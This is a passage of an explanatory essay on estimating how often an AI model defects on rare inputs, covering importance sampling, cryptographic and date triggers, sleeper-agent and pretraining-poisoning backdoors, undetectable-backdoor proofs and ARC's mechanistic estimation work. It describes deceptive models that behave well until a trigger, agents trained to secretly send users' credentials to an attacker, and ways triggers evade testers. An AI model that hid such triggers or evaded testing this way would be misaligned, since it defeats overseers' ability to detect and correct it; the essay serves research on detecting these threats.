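The probability of sampling each string is above zero, so the support condition holds and the estimate is unbiased. But if a billion computers had each tried a billion strings a second since the Big Bang, the chance that any of them had found the secret string would be about $4\times10^{-42}$.

A program that prints the secret string half the time is a much better proposal, with $q(D)=0.5$. If SHA-256 is as hard to reverse as cryptographers believe, only whoever chose the string can write that program. If an efficient proposal gave the string a probability of even $10^{-9}$, a tester could reverse the hash by running the proposal a few billion times, hashing every output and keeping the match. The same argument rules out adaptive proposals and random walks, since these are also programs that output strings.

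A tester who knew the rule could find a string that meets a shorter hash condition. About one string in $2^{40}$, or a trillion, has a hash that starts with 40 zero bits, which is close to the coverage of the chatbot's trigger phrase. At a billion hashes a second, finding one would take about 18 minutes and would not require running the model. The tester could then put that string into every test conversation.

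### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, published as a factoring challenge. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested imagining a model that behaves well until it sees the correct factors. Checking them takes one multiplication, but nobody has published them.

If both primes have 1,024 bits, there are about $2^{1013.5}$ primes to choose from, and a random guess has a probability of about $10^{-305}$ of being right. A proposal could do better by running a factoring algorithm, but, as with hashes, a proposal that produced the factors often enough to be useful could be run repeatedly to factor the number.

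The factors may well become public, even if the secret string never does. On a cryptography mailing list, Mattsson (2023) offered the bet *$2050 that no quantum computer will break RSA2048 before 2050*, and the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein accepted it. Bernstein expects someone to announce the factors long before 2050, and had already bet publicly on 2032.

After an announcement, the factors would appear in news stories and on web pages. If one conversation in a million contained them, a service with a billion daily conversations would trigger the model 1,000 times a day. Testers could add the factors to their tests the day they were announced, but people might have been relying on the model for years by then. The factors would also be better evidence of the date than any newspaper, because testers can't fake them in advance.

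### Poor coverage and a poor target

In the chatbot example, the target distribution included the trigger phrase, but the proposal missed it. The factoring trigger has almost no probability under the target if the target is today's traffic. An estimate of zero is then almost exactly right, and the danger comes from the difference between today's traffic and the later deployment.

| Trigger | Probability under today's target | Probability in the dangerous deployment | Best coverage for a tester who knows the rule |
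|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's phrase | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | Close to 1 |
| Year 2032 | Close to 0 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 for a date field, unknown for whole documents |
| Secret string | About $10^{-77}$ per random string | Up to whoever holds the string | Negligible |
| RSA-2048 factors | About $10^{-305}$ per guess | Perhaps $10^{-6}$ after publication | Negligible until publication |

More draws or a better proposal can improve coverage, but neither helps if testers are estimating the wrong quantity. Even a perfect method would report a defection probability of about $10^{-77}$ for the secret string. If testers measured the probability of ordinary failures as $10^{-9}$, give or take $10^{-12}$, that uncertainty alone would be about $10^{65}$ times the defection probability. Developers who trained the model to reduce the total estimate would get no useful signal about the trigger.

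The Alignment Research Center suggests widening the target distribution by adding noise to the training inputs. In the limit, this gives the uniform distribution, which contains every catastrophic input. But it warns that these inputs may be highly unrealistic and may represent only a small share of those that would arise in practice. It also accepts that a deceptive system could still pick a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve.

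Hilton also raises the possibility of defining the target by a rule instead of a sampling procedure. The target could be "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros", or conversations that contain the correct factors of RSA-2048. The second target lies entirely in $D$, so it is no longer a poor target. But coverage is hopeless, because testers can check whether a conversation belongs to the target but can't produce one that does. Only a method that doesn't need samples could use such a target, and someone would still have to think of the right puzzle.

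### Backdoors that people have trained into language models

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when a secret trigger appears. The talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* explains that researchers use backdoors to study defection because backdoored and deceptive models both have to behave almost exactly like an ordinary model on normal inputs. Imagining that an attacker plants the backdoor is a way of assuming the worst case about training.

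Models with date triggers already exist. According to *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), Hubinger and colleagues built the original "sleeper agents" in 2024 with triggers such as the stated year, and the harmful behaviour survived safety training. Also in 2024, Price and colleagues used news headlines from after the model's training data ended as triggers, which is closer to Hilton's example.

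Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents that secretly send the user's credentials to an attacker when the system date is in 2026. Each of six versions did this on at least 99.6% of 1,000 requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of the same requests with earlier dates. The agents never mentioned it in their replies, and alignment benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones.

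A tester who thought of dates would find this backdoor easily. Choosing the system year at random from a 20-year range that includes 2026 gives a coverage of about 5%, even if only one year works. The backdoor can also leak on other dates. At a leak rate of 0.6%, 1,000 ordinary requests would produce about six thefts, so naive sampling would probably find the behaviour without the trigger. However, one version leaked in none of the 1,000 requests.

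Pallakonda and colleagues also found that making the model's output more random exposes the backdoor. For one small agent, this raised the leak rate from 0.3% to about 1.3%. It is a simple proposal that needs no knowledge of the trigger, although the tester must recognise the theft. Extra reinforcement learning roughly halved the higher rate, so an attacker can make the method less effective.

Other backdoors leak much less. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in 0.1% of a model's pretraining text that survived the normal later stages of training. The planted behaviour appeared at a rate of 0.0% on clean prompts. When a rare string served as the trigger, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of tasks. If all the tasks were equally vulnerable, that would be about 0.35% per attempt, so even a tester who guessed the trigger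 would need hundreds of tries to be fairly sure of seeing the behaviour.

A nearly correct guess at the trigger may also fail to set off the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats a hateful phrase when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The detection method correctly pointed to prompts about deployment, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them made the model repeat the phrase.

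These experiments show that training can tie harmful behaviour closely to a trigger and that later training may not remove it, but not that such behaviour arises unless someone plants it. Testers can also easily produce these triggers once they know what they are, unlike a secret string or the factors of RSA-2048.

### Backdoors with cryptographic proofs

Cryptographers have proved that harder triggers are possible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, start with a simple construction that works for any neural network. The attacker divides the input numbers into $m$ groups and picks a secret pattern of $m$ bits. The backdoor opens only if, in every group, the count of non-negative numbers is odd or even as the pattern requires. Any fixed input opens it with probability $2^{-m}$ over the choice of pattern, so for every proposal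 chosen without knowledge of the pattern,

$$\mathbb{E}[q(D)]=2^{-m}.$$

No design does better on average than uniform guessing, but the attacker can turn any input into a trigger by changing the signs of at most $m+1$ numbers. This construction's weakness is that anyone who reads the network's structure can discover the backdoor and use it.

The next construction replaces the pattern with a digital signature. The network contains a public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Even a tester who reads every weight can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored network differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. So no efficient proposal can cover the backdoor, even one designed with full knowledge of the model. Testers might still notice the signature check, which would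 be a good reason not to use the network.

Goldwasser and colleagues also hide the backdoor's existence in two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored network from a clean one, assuming that certain problems are hard to solve, including some that modern cryptography also relies on.

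Extending this stronger result to realistic models has been difficult:

- *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the original proof needs weights from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models don't have.
- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if honest developers also scramble their models with indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique hides how a program works without changing what it does, and it remains impractical.
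- A proof for pre-trained image classifiers compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original and not with the original itself, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026).
- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that even unlimited computing power gives little help in detecting backdoors in some deep networks. The first layer must consist of fixed random numbers that compress the input, and the later layers must be smooth in a particular sense. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs with nearly identical outputs, which could help something harmful pass a filter, but it doesn't make the network carry out a chosen harmful action.

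None of these results shows that ordinary training would produce such a backdoor in a large language model. But the signature construction is already a serious problem for testers who rely on samples, because it needs only a standard assumption and works with any classifier.

Testers could instead try to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game. An attacker picks a function, receives a random trigger, and builds a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the first on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A defender sees either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered one with the trigger, and has to say which.

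With unlimited computing power, the defender nearly always wins if $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/V$, where $V$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. The defender learns from ordinary examples what the answer should be, and raises the alarm if the function's answer differs. A rarer trigger makes this easier because it affects fewer of the examples, but it also makes the trigger harder for a tester to find by sampling. Christiano and colleagues show that, with realistic computing limits, the defence can fail for general programs under cryptographic assumptions that include obfuscation. It works efficiently for some simpler classes, such as decision trees on uniformly random inputs.

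### What would count as a good enough estimate

The Alignment Research Center concedes that accurate estimates are probably infeasible in general, because the problem is at least NP-hard. An efficient solution to it would also efficiently solve every problem whose answers are easy to check. But it argues that an estimate can be good enough without being accurate, and illustrates this with 3-SAT.

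A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition offers up to three ways to satisfy it, such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_3$ is false, or $x_4$ is true". Suppose a model defects whenever its input satisfies every condition in a formula $F$. A random input satisfies a condition on three different variables with probability 7/8. If we treat the conditions as independent, the estimate for $c$ conditions is

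$$p(D)\approx\left(\tfrac78\right)^{c}.$$

For the centre's example, with three conditions and five variables, this gives 0.67, while the true value is 20/32, or 0.625. Using more of the formula's structure, such as whether "true" appears in its conditions more often than "false", can improve the estimate.

The simple estimate is exactly right on average over randomly chosen $F$. With 100 variables and 500 conditions, it gives about $10^{-29}$ as the fraction of inputs that satisfy $F$, or an average of 13 inputs out of $2^{100}$. But most random formulas of this size have no satisfying input, and a few have very many. The estimate is therefore wrong for nearly every formula, much as an unbiased estimate can be wrong in nearly every run.

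The centre considers this estimate acceptable if $F$ really was random, because nothing better is known about $F$. The estimate would be very bad if training had selected $F$ for having many satisfying inputs, but then the training process would show that the relevant information can be found with no more computation than training took. The centre therefore wants estimates that use all the information in the model or its training process. If a model deliberately waits for a trigger, some information about that plan should exist, and a good enough estimate would take it into account.

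For RSA-2048, the estimate would have to include the model's own expectation that someone will publish the factors. This would raise the estimated danger far above $10^{-305}$ and help with a poor target without requiring testers to produce the trigger. So far such a method is only hoped for. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, the Alignment Research Center itself recommends a series of posts on the difficulties by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there. In a comment on one of them, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to the centre wrote that the answers to most of its questions were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting.

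In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The centre's argument relies on NP-hardness, not on the hypothesis, and whether NP-hard problems have efficient solutions is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Also, a faster way to decide whether a formula has a satisfying input doesn't necessarily give a faster way to count such inputs, and the count determines $p(D)$.

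The refutation doesn't enable testers to produce the triggers either. It concerns how running time grows for very large formulas, and doesn't establish how long it would take to reverse one SHA-256 hash. Written as a 3-SAT formula, that task needs many thousands of variables, while the secret string has only 256 bits to guess. Algorithms faster than exponential already existed for factoring, and they have not factored RSA-2048.

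With a practical, efficient algorithm for 3-SAT, a tester who could write down a trigger's condition could solve for an input that meets it, and coverage of the secret string and the RSA-2048 factors could rise to nearly 1. The algorithm would also break the signature backdoor, because one-way functions would no longer exist. It would help much less with the model that waits for 2032, since nobody can write down in advance what the real 2032 will look like.

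## Using model internals to choose the samples or to replace them

Testers who have a model's weights can look inside the model for signs of a defection region before any sample lands in one. A hybrid estimator uses the model's internals to design the proposal, then samples and reweights as usual. A mechanistic estimate replaces the samples with a calculation from the model's weights and structure.

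Some of the methods described earlier already combine sampling with model internals. Wu and Hilton used gradients to tilt their proposals towards a target token, and Angell and colleagues built theirs by weakening a refusal direction in the model's activations.

### Finding the chatbot's trigger from the inside

Suppose the chatbot's testers examine its weights and find a branch, a part of the network that becomes active after one three-word opening and alters the code the chatbot writes. They build a new proposal that starts 10% of conversations with this opening, draws another 10% from the target, and draws the rest from their old generator. This raises $q(D)$ from $10^{-12}$ to about 0.1. A million draws then contain about 100,000 defections, enough to estimate $p(D)$ to within about 0.3%.

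If the testers misread the branch and chose the wrong words, the importance weights would still keep the estimate unbiased. But only the draws from the target would cover $D$, and about 90% of runs would miss $D$, as with the defensive mixture.

Looking inside a model may produce a detector instead of a list of trigger words. Say the testers have a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, and it flags one real conversation in 10,000 but 90% of those in $D$. If they draw from the target and keep only flagged conversations, then

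$$q(D)=\frac{0.9\times10^{-6}}{10^{-4}}=0.009,$$

which is 9,000 times the coverage of naive sampling. To collect a million flagged conversations, though, they would have to screen ten billion. The probe spares them the work of generating and grading most of the replies, but the model still has to process every conversation.

This proposal also gives no probability to the unflagged tenth of $D$, so the estimate of $p(D)$ averages $0.9\times10^{-6}$. If the probe responds to a feature that the defection doesn't involve, $q(D)$ could be zero. Drawing a share of the samples from the target would restore the support condition, but coverage would again be no better than those samples provide.

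### Three conditions with a probability of one in a million

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how structure can replace samples. A program examines a model's output and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions are all true. Each is true with probability $10^{-6}$. If the structure of the model and its inputs shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

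$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}.$$

Naive sampling would need about $10^{18}$ draws to see one catastrophe. The centre estimates that measuring the conditions separately takes roughly three million draws in total, which gives one expected hit per condition. An estimate from so few hits would be rather unreliable, because at least one condition would have no hits in 75% of runs, making the product of the estimated probabilities zero. With three million draws per condition, the product is zero in 14% of runs, so a few million each are enough for a rough estimate.

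The gain depends on the conditions being independent, which a few million draws can't confirm. Suppose the model has a trigger with probability $10^{-9}$ that makes all three conditions true at once. The trigger accounts for only 0.1% of each condition's probability, too little to notice, but it raises the probability of a catastrophe to about $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate.

A model with a hidden plan might well have this kind of dependence, since the plan could cause all three conditions together. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the weights. The example is only partly mechanistic, because it still uses samples to measure each condition. The centre notes that understanding the structure of the conditions could further reduce the number of samples.

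### Winer's rule about unseen behaviour

Nobody has a precise definition of "mechanistic". In Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), the researcher Michael Winer explains the centre's usual working rule: never assume that the behaviour you haven't seen resembles the behaviour you have seen. The rule covers the model, its parts and anything built from them. Winer gives four examples of what it forbids:

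- assuming that a model's average loss (a measure of its error) is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs
- assuming that two neurons are correlated because their activations were correlated on 100 samples of the inputs
- making the same assumption about the neurons when the 100 samples come from a mechanistically calculated description of an earlier layer
- building a very complicated object mechanistically from the model, running it on 100 samples, and assuming that the sample average equals its true average

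Winer illustrates the rule with prime factors. Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, counting repeated factors. For example, $12=2\times2\times3$ has three, so $\lambda(12)=-1$. The task is to estimate the average of $\lambda$ over the numbers from 1 to $2^{30}$, or about a billion:

$$S=\frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{i=1}^{2^{30}}\lambda(i).$$

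Someone who checks a set $A$ of $m$ numbers could use either of these estimates:

$$\hat S_{\text{sampling}}=\frac1m\sum_{i\in A}\lambda(i),\qquad \hat S_{\text{mechanistic}}=\frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{i\in A}\lambda(i).$$

Among the first 20 numbers, 8 have an even number of prime factors and 12 have an odd number, so the sum is −4. Treating these numbers as a sample gives $-4/20=-0.2$. The mechanistic estimate starts from the assumptions that $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common and that the value at one number carries no information about the others. Each unchecked number therefore counts as zero, and the estimate is $-4/2^{30}$, or about $-4\times10^{-9}$.

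The set $A$ can be random in both cases. Winer allows random choices about what to examine, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the rest being similar.

The next table compares the estimates after 10,000 random checks. It also includes a function that always equals $+1$.

| Function | True average | Sampling | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves like coin flips | About ±0.00003 | About ±0.01 | About ±0.0000001 |
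| Always +1, structure unknown | 1 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Always +1, structure known | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mechanistic estimate has about 1/300 of the error for coin flips, because random noise in the checked values barely affects it. But the estimate is almost completely wrong for a function that is always $+1$, unless someone supplies the reason for the pattern.

Winer acknowledges that an estimate of this kind could perform terribly if its assumptions are false. Mathematicians have proved that the two values of $\lambda$ are equally common in the long run. Winer wrote that the independence assumption was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the sum of the first $N$ values grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt N$, much as it would with coin flips, but full independence is a stronger claim.

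### Why a hybrid is still sampling

Winer's fourth example rules out hybrids, in which a tester may derive every detail of $q$ from the model's weights but still averages $f(x)p(x)/q(x)$ over the draws and treats the result as the average over all possible draws. With the chatbot's original generator, $f(x)p(x)/q(x)$ is at most $2\times10^{-9}$ for each draw in a typical run, but a million for a draw in $D$, which a typical run doesn't include.

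Under the rule, the testers could add up the target probabilities of the failing conversations they found in the same run, and then add a structural estimate for everything else. This is equivalent to dividing by $2^{30}$ instead of $m$. If each conversation in $B$ has a target probability of $10^{-40}$, half a million of them contribute only $5\times10^{-35}$. To recover the correct value of $10^{-9}$ for $p(B)$, the testers would have to explain from the model's structure why rewording a request works in general.

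The same is true of $D$. If the testers' structural estimate leaves out the branch that responds to the trigger phrase, the total is still far too low. Following the rule stops them from drawing a false conclusion from the samples, but they still have to find the branch.

The rule is stricter than is statistically necessary. A run of draws from the target distribution with no defections puts an upper limit on $p(D)$ whatever the model's structure, and so does a hybrid run in which a share of the draws come from the target. The argument for mechanistic estimates is that they might usefully estimate probabilities far below that limit, which sampling without knowledge of the model can't do.

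### The matching sampling principle

The centre's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as naive sampling with similar computing time. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ in context $c$ on a random input $x$. For every type of model $M$, the principle says that a mechanistic estimator $G$ exists. For every $\theta$, there should also be an explanation $\pi$ of the model's structure, no longer than the parameters up to a constant factor, such that

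$$\mathbb{E}_c\Bigl[\bigl(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of naive sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ draws. $G$ may take about as long as those draws would.

The context is there to keep the explanation from simply stating the answer. With many possible contexts, a short explanation can't list all the answers, so it has to contain something more general.

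Alignment Research Center uses a small example to explain why it expects to match sampling in general but not always to beat it by much. Suppose a circuit takes 100 input bits but its output depends only on the first ten, and by chance it outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation can identify which bits matter, but $G$ has to run the circuit to find the 49%. With 512 runs, it can check half the combinations and assume that half of the rest output 1. The typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random draws.

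Because an explanation is useful only if someone can find it, a second version of the principle adds an "explaining" algorithm that runs alongside training and takes about as long. This would roughly double the cost of training, which the centre considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

### Treating a sampler as a new model

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that "random sampling" was too broad a term, because importance sampling is often much better than naive sampling. The reader suggested using the centre's methods to build better proposals, which would produce a hybrid. The post's author replied that a mechanistic estimator should beat every sampling method, because it can exploit any structure that a clever proposal exploits. The author also sketched an argument that this almost follows from the matching sampling principle:

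1. Take any unbiased sampling method $\text{Est}(M_\theta,r)$, where $r$ stands for its random coin flips.
2. Treat the entire method as a new type of model, $M'_\theta(x)=\text{Est}(M_\theta,x)$, with the coin flips as its input.
3. The average output of $M'$ is then the quantity that the sampler was estimating.
4. Apply the principle to $M'$ with $\varepsilon=1$. This gives a mechanistic estimate whose squared error is no larger than the sampler's variance, in about the time that the sampler takes.

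The reader agreed that replacing random choices with deliberate ones is usually a good idea, but maintained that exploiting structure is what matters, with or without sampling.

Step 2 is legitimate because a sampler is also a computation that starts from a random input. The author acknowledged that the argument doesn't provide a single estimator that works for every number of draws, because a sampler that makes 1,000 draws and one that makes a million are different models, and the principle allows a different estimator for each. The argument also applies only to unbiased samplers, so it excludes self-normalised methods such as MHIS.

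The argument has a bigger weakness for defection, because a sampler with poor coverage has such a large variance that matching it is easy. The chatbot's importance sampler has a variance of $10^{-6}$ after a million draws. A program that always prints zero uses no information about $D$, yet its squared error is $\mu^2$, or about $10^{-12}$, which is a million times smaller. Even a million naive draws have a variance of about $10^{-12}$, no better than printing zero.

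The guarantee is informative about $D$ only if the tester applies the argument to a sampler that already covers $D$ well. Under the principle, a good estimator exists for such a sampler, but the tester would need to know the trigger phrase to build the sampler.

The word "beat" is also too strong in general. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than naive sampling. It measures performance by cumulative squared error, which is roughly the squared error added up over increasing budgets. For naive sampling, the squared error shrinks like $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$, which has an infinite sum. A finite sum would correspond to a logarithmic speed-up.

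Hilton and colleagues found mechanistic estimators with this speed-up for several problems, including estimating the share of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula similar to 3-SAT. But in December 2026 they announced a counterexample showing that the speed-up isn't always possible. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, and it was checked in the proof language Lean. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only equal performance.

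The counterexample does remove one way of making the principle precise. If mechanistic estimators could always beat naive sampling, researchers could have AI systems search for estimators that beat it, without first defining "mechanistic". Hilton and colleagues also point out that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random inputs with evenly spread ones, often achieve the same speed-up without being mechanistic.

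### Averages that can hide a deceptive model

The principle requires accuracy on average over contexts. The version with an explaining algorithm also averages over the random seeds used in training, so an estimator could meet the requirement while failing completely on a rare deceptive model.

Suppose one training run in a million produces a model that defects in one conversation in 1,000, and the estimator gives that model a defection rate of zero. This mistake adds $10^{-6}\times(10^{-3})^2=10^{-12}$ to the average squared error. If ordinary failures also have a probability of about $10^{-3}$, the variance of a single draw is about $10^{-3}$. An estimator can then have an average squared error of up to about $10^{-9}$, 1,000 times what the mistake adds, and still match the accuracy of a million draws.

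The requirement can also be too loose when every training run produces the same defection. A squared error of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to an error of about $3\times10^{-5}$, so an estimator could miss a defection region of probability $10^{-6}$ in every model and still meet the requirement.

The main version of the principle offers some protection against deliberate selection. It covers every $\theta$, including parameters chosen by an opponent, and the explanation may describe how the opponent chose them. If a training method reliably produces deceptive models, those models also dominate the average over seeds, so the estimator has to account for them. The guarantee is weakest for deceptive models that training rarely produces and for those that defect only in rare contexts.

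### Random networks without samples

The most complete results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They set the weights at random and estimated each network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

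Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks the cumulants of the activations through the network. Cumulants are statistics that summarize a distribution, such as means, variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order describe how the distribution differs from a normal one.

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. At each set of weights, calculate how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants.
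3. At each activation function, which in most of the experiments turns negative values into zero, calculate the new cumulants approximately.
4. Repeat to the last layer and read off the estimated mean.

Tracking cumulants up to a higher order $K$ takes more computation but is more accurate if the network is wide enough. The method never runs the network on an input. It gives the same answer each time, so its error is entirely bias, whereas the error of unbiased sampling is entirely variance.

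Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, their best method can reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling needs time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be at most of order $1/n^2$. The error is averaged over the random weights.

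In experiments on networks of width 256, the estimates were compared with averages over 17 billion inputs. At equal computing cost, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling gained only a factor of 1 to 10 over naive sampling.

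Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events, using networks with four hidden layers. They replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so that the mean output became the probability that a value exceeded 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 naive draws, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around $2\times10^{-6}$. At those probabilities, naive sampling would have an error of about 1,000%, and always guessing zero has an error of 100%. The method beat all the alternatives they tried down to probabilities of roughly $2\times10^{-8}$. Below that, no method did much better than always guessing zero.

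The alternatives were naive sampling, two ways of extrapolating from naive samples, and always guessing zero. Importance sampling was not among them, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two approaches is better. Comparing them would be informative because importance sampling might do well here. The event is exceeding a threshold, and a gradient can guide a proposal toward events of that kind.

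### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the centre and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods. Each entry receives the weights of a random MLP and must estimate the average activation of every neuron within a fixed computing budget. The ranking depends on the estimates for the last layer. Entrants may use sampling, mechanistic estimation or a hybrid.

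According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the two main phases had these settings:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Depth | 32 layers | 16 layers |
| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Budget in arithmetic operations | $2.72\times10^{11}$ | $2.2\times10^{12}$ |
| Prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Both budgets are enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation, though they still expected depth to be a challenge. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their method grows in proportion to $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, while sampling error doesn't grow with depth. If the conjecture is right, the change reduced their method's squared error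 by a factor of about 500 for third-order cumulants.

One entry beat random sampling without being mechanistic. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used a fixed set of evenly spread inputs that didn't depend on the network. On 50 public test networks, its mean squared error was about 2.7 times lower than naive sampling's. Its score was 4.2 times better, because the scoring also rewards methods that use less of the budget. Treating the average over these inputs as the average over all inputs breaks Winer's rule, even though they aren't chosen at random.

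Published entries may not be typical of the best ones. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a participant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than the participant's own, nearly all of them without a public description.

The best Phase 1 results are evidence against cumulant propagation in deep, narrow networks, but they don't rule out other mechanistic methods there. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer separate prizes for the most useful ideas, and say the centre is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling.

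### Trained transformers

No published result shows a mechanistic method beating importance sampling on a trained transformer. QLD did worse than both importance sampling methods in Wu and Hilton's experiment, but it isn't mechanistic under Winer's rule, because it recombines sampled activations and treats them as representative.

Training causes problems for cumulant propagation because it selects weights for a purpose, which can create structure that is extremely unlikely in a random network. Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in a small experiment, where they trained one network to copy another by minimising their mechanistic estimate of the error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their method has good guarantees only for random networks. The challenge's organisers describe developing methods for trained networks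 as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

Wu and colleagues propose separating a trained network's weights into a random part and a structured part selected by training. They leave this for future work, along with networks designed by an opponent. Both would probably require access to the training or selection process.

### Structure that the explanation leaves out

A mechanistic estimate, like an importance sampling estimate, can be far too low because it leaves out something important. Suppose an explanation predicts that a model's output averages zero, and the estimator then runs the model on 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Alignment Research Center says the estimator should return $100/2^n$, which is about $10^{-28}$ for 100 input bits. If the model always outputs 1, naive sampling would correctly return 1.

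The centre replies that such a regular pattern must have a short explanation, and that the estimator should receive it. Winer extends this to any assumption that turns out to be false, saying that a better argument should exist that accounts for the failure. But he also says that the centre doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

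The estimator doesn't have to check the explanation either. The centre argues this is acceptable because the guarantee already covers the whole procedure's accuracy, averaged over training runs. That average may do little to reassure a tester worried about one unusual model.

### Weights that hide how they work

Someone could also scramble a model so thoroughly that no one could learn anything useful from its weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible for any program. Winer accepts that standard mechanistic analysis would then be hopeless in the worst case.

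The centre's answer is to watch the model during training and record each new piece of structure in the explanation as it appears. If the model learns a scientific fact that its developers don't know, the explanation should then include that fact too. An estimate based on the explanation could then be used to detect a plan that depends on the fact.

This might work for a developer who controls the training. It doesn't help a tester who downloads a model that somebody else has scrambled, because the tester has only the finished weights and can't go back and watch the training.

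### Inputs that testers know only from examples

The random-network results assume an exact formula for the input distribution. Testers of a real chatbot have only a collection of past conversations, and nobody can work out from the model's weights how often people ask for help with homework, for example.

Winer proposes using samples to learn about the inputs while still analysing the model mechanistically. He considers this safe because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, or even fool them, while nothing has shaped the inputs in that way. He makes an exception for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples.

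A simple case shows how much this could help. Suppose the input is a single number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the tester knows the standard deviation but not the mean. The model fails if the number is above 4, which has a probability of about $3.2\times10^{-5}$. A sample of 1,000 inputs would probably contain no failures, so naive sampling would estimate the probability as zero. If the tester instead uses the 1,000 inputs to estimate the mean, and calculates the probability of exceeding 4 from that, the typical error is about 13% of the true probability. Naive sampling would need about 1.8 million inputs to be as accurate.

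The calculation works because the tester knows the shape of the distribution and where the model fails. With real conversations, the tester would have to choose a family of distributions and fit it to the examples. If the fitted distribution gives the trigger phrase far too little probability, even a perfect analysis of the model will underestimate $p(D)$. The fit would be even harder for a model that waits until 2032 to defect, because today's examples contain no conversations from that year.

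Winer says the centre has spent very little time on real input distributions but now sees them as a series of well-defined technical questions.
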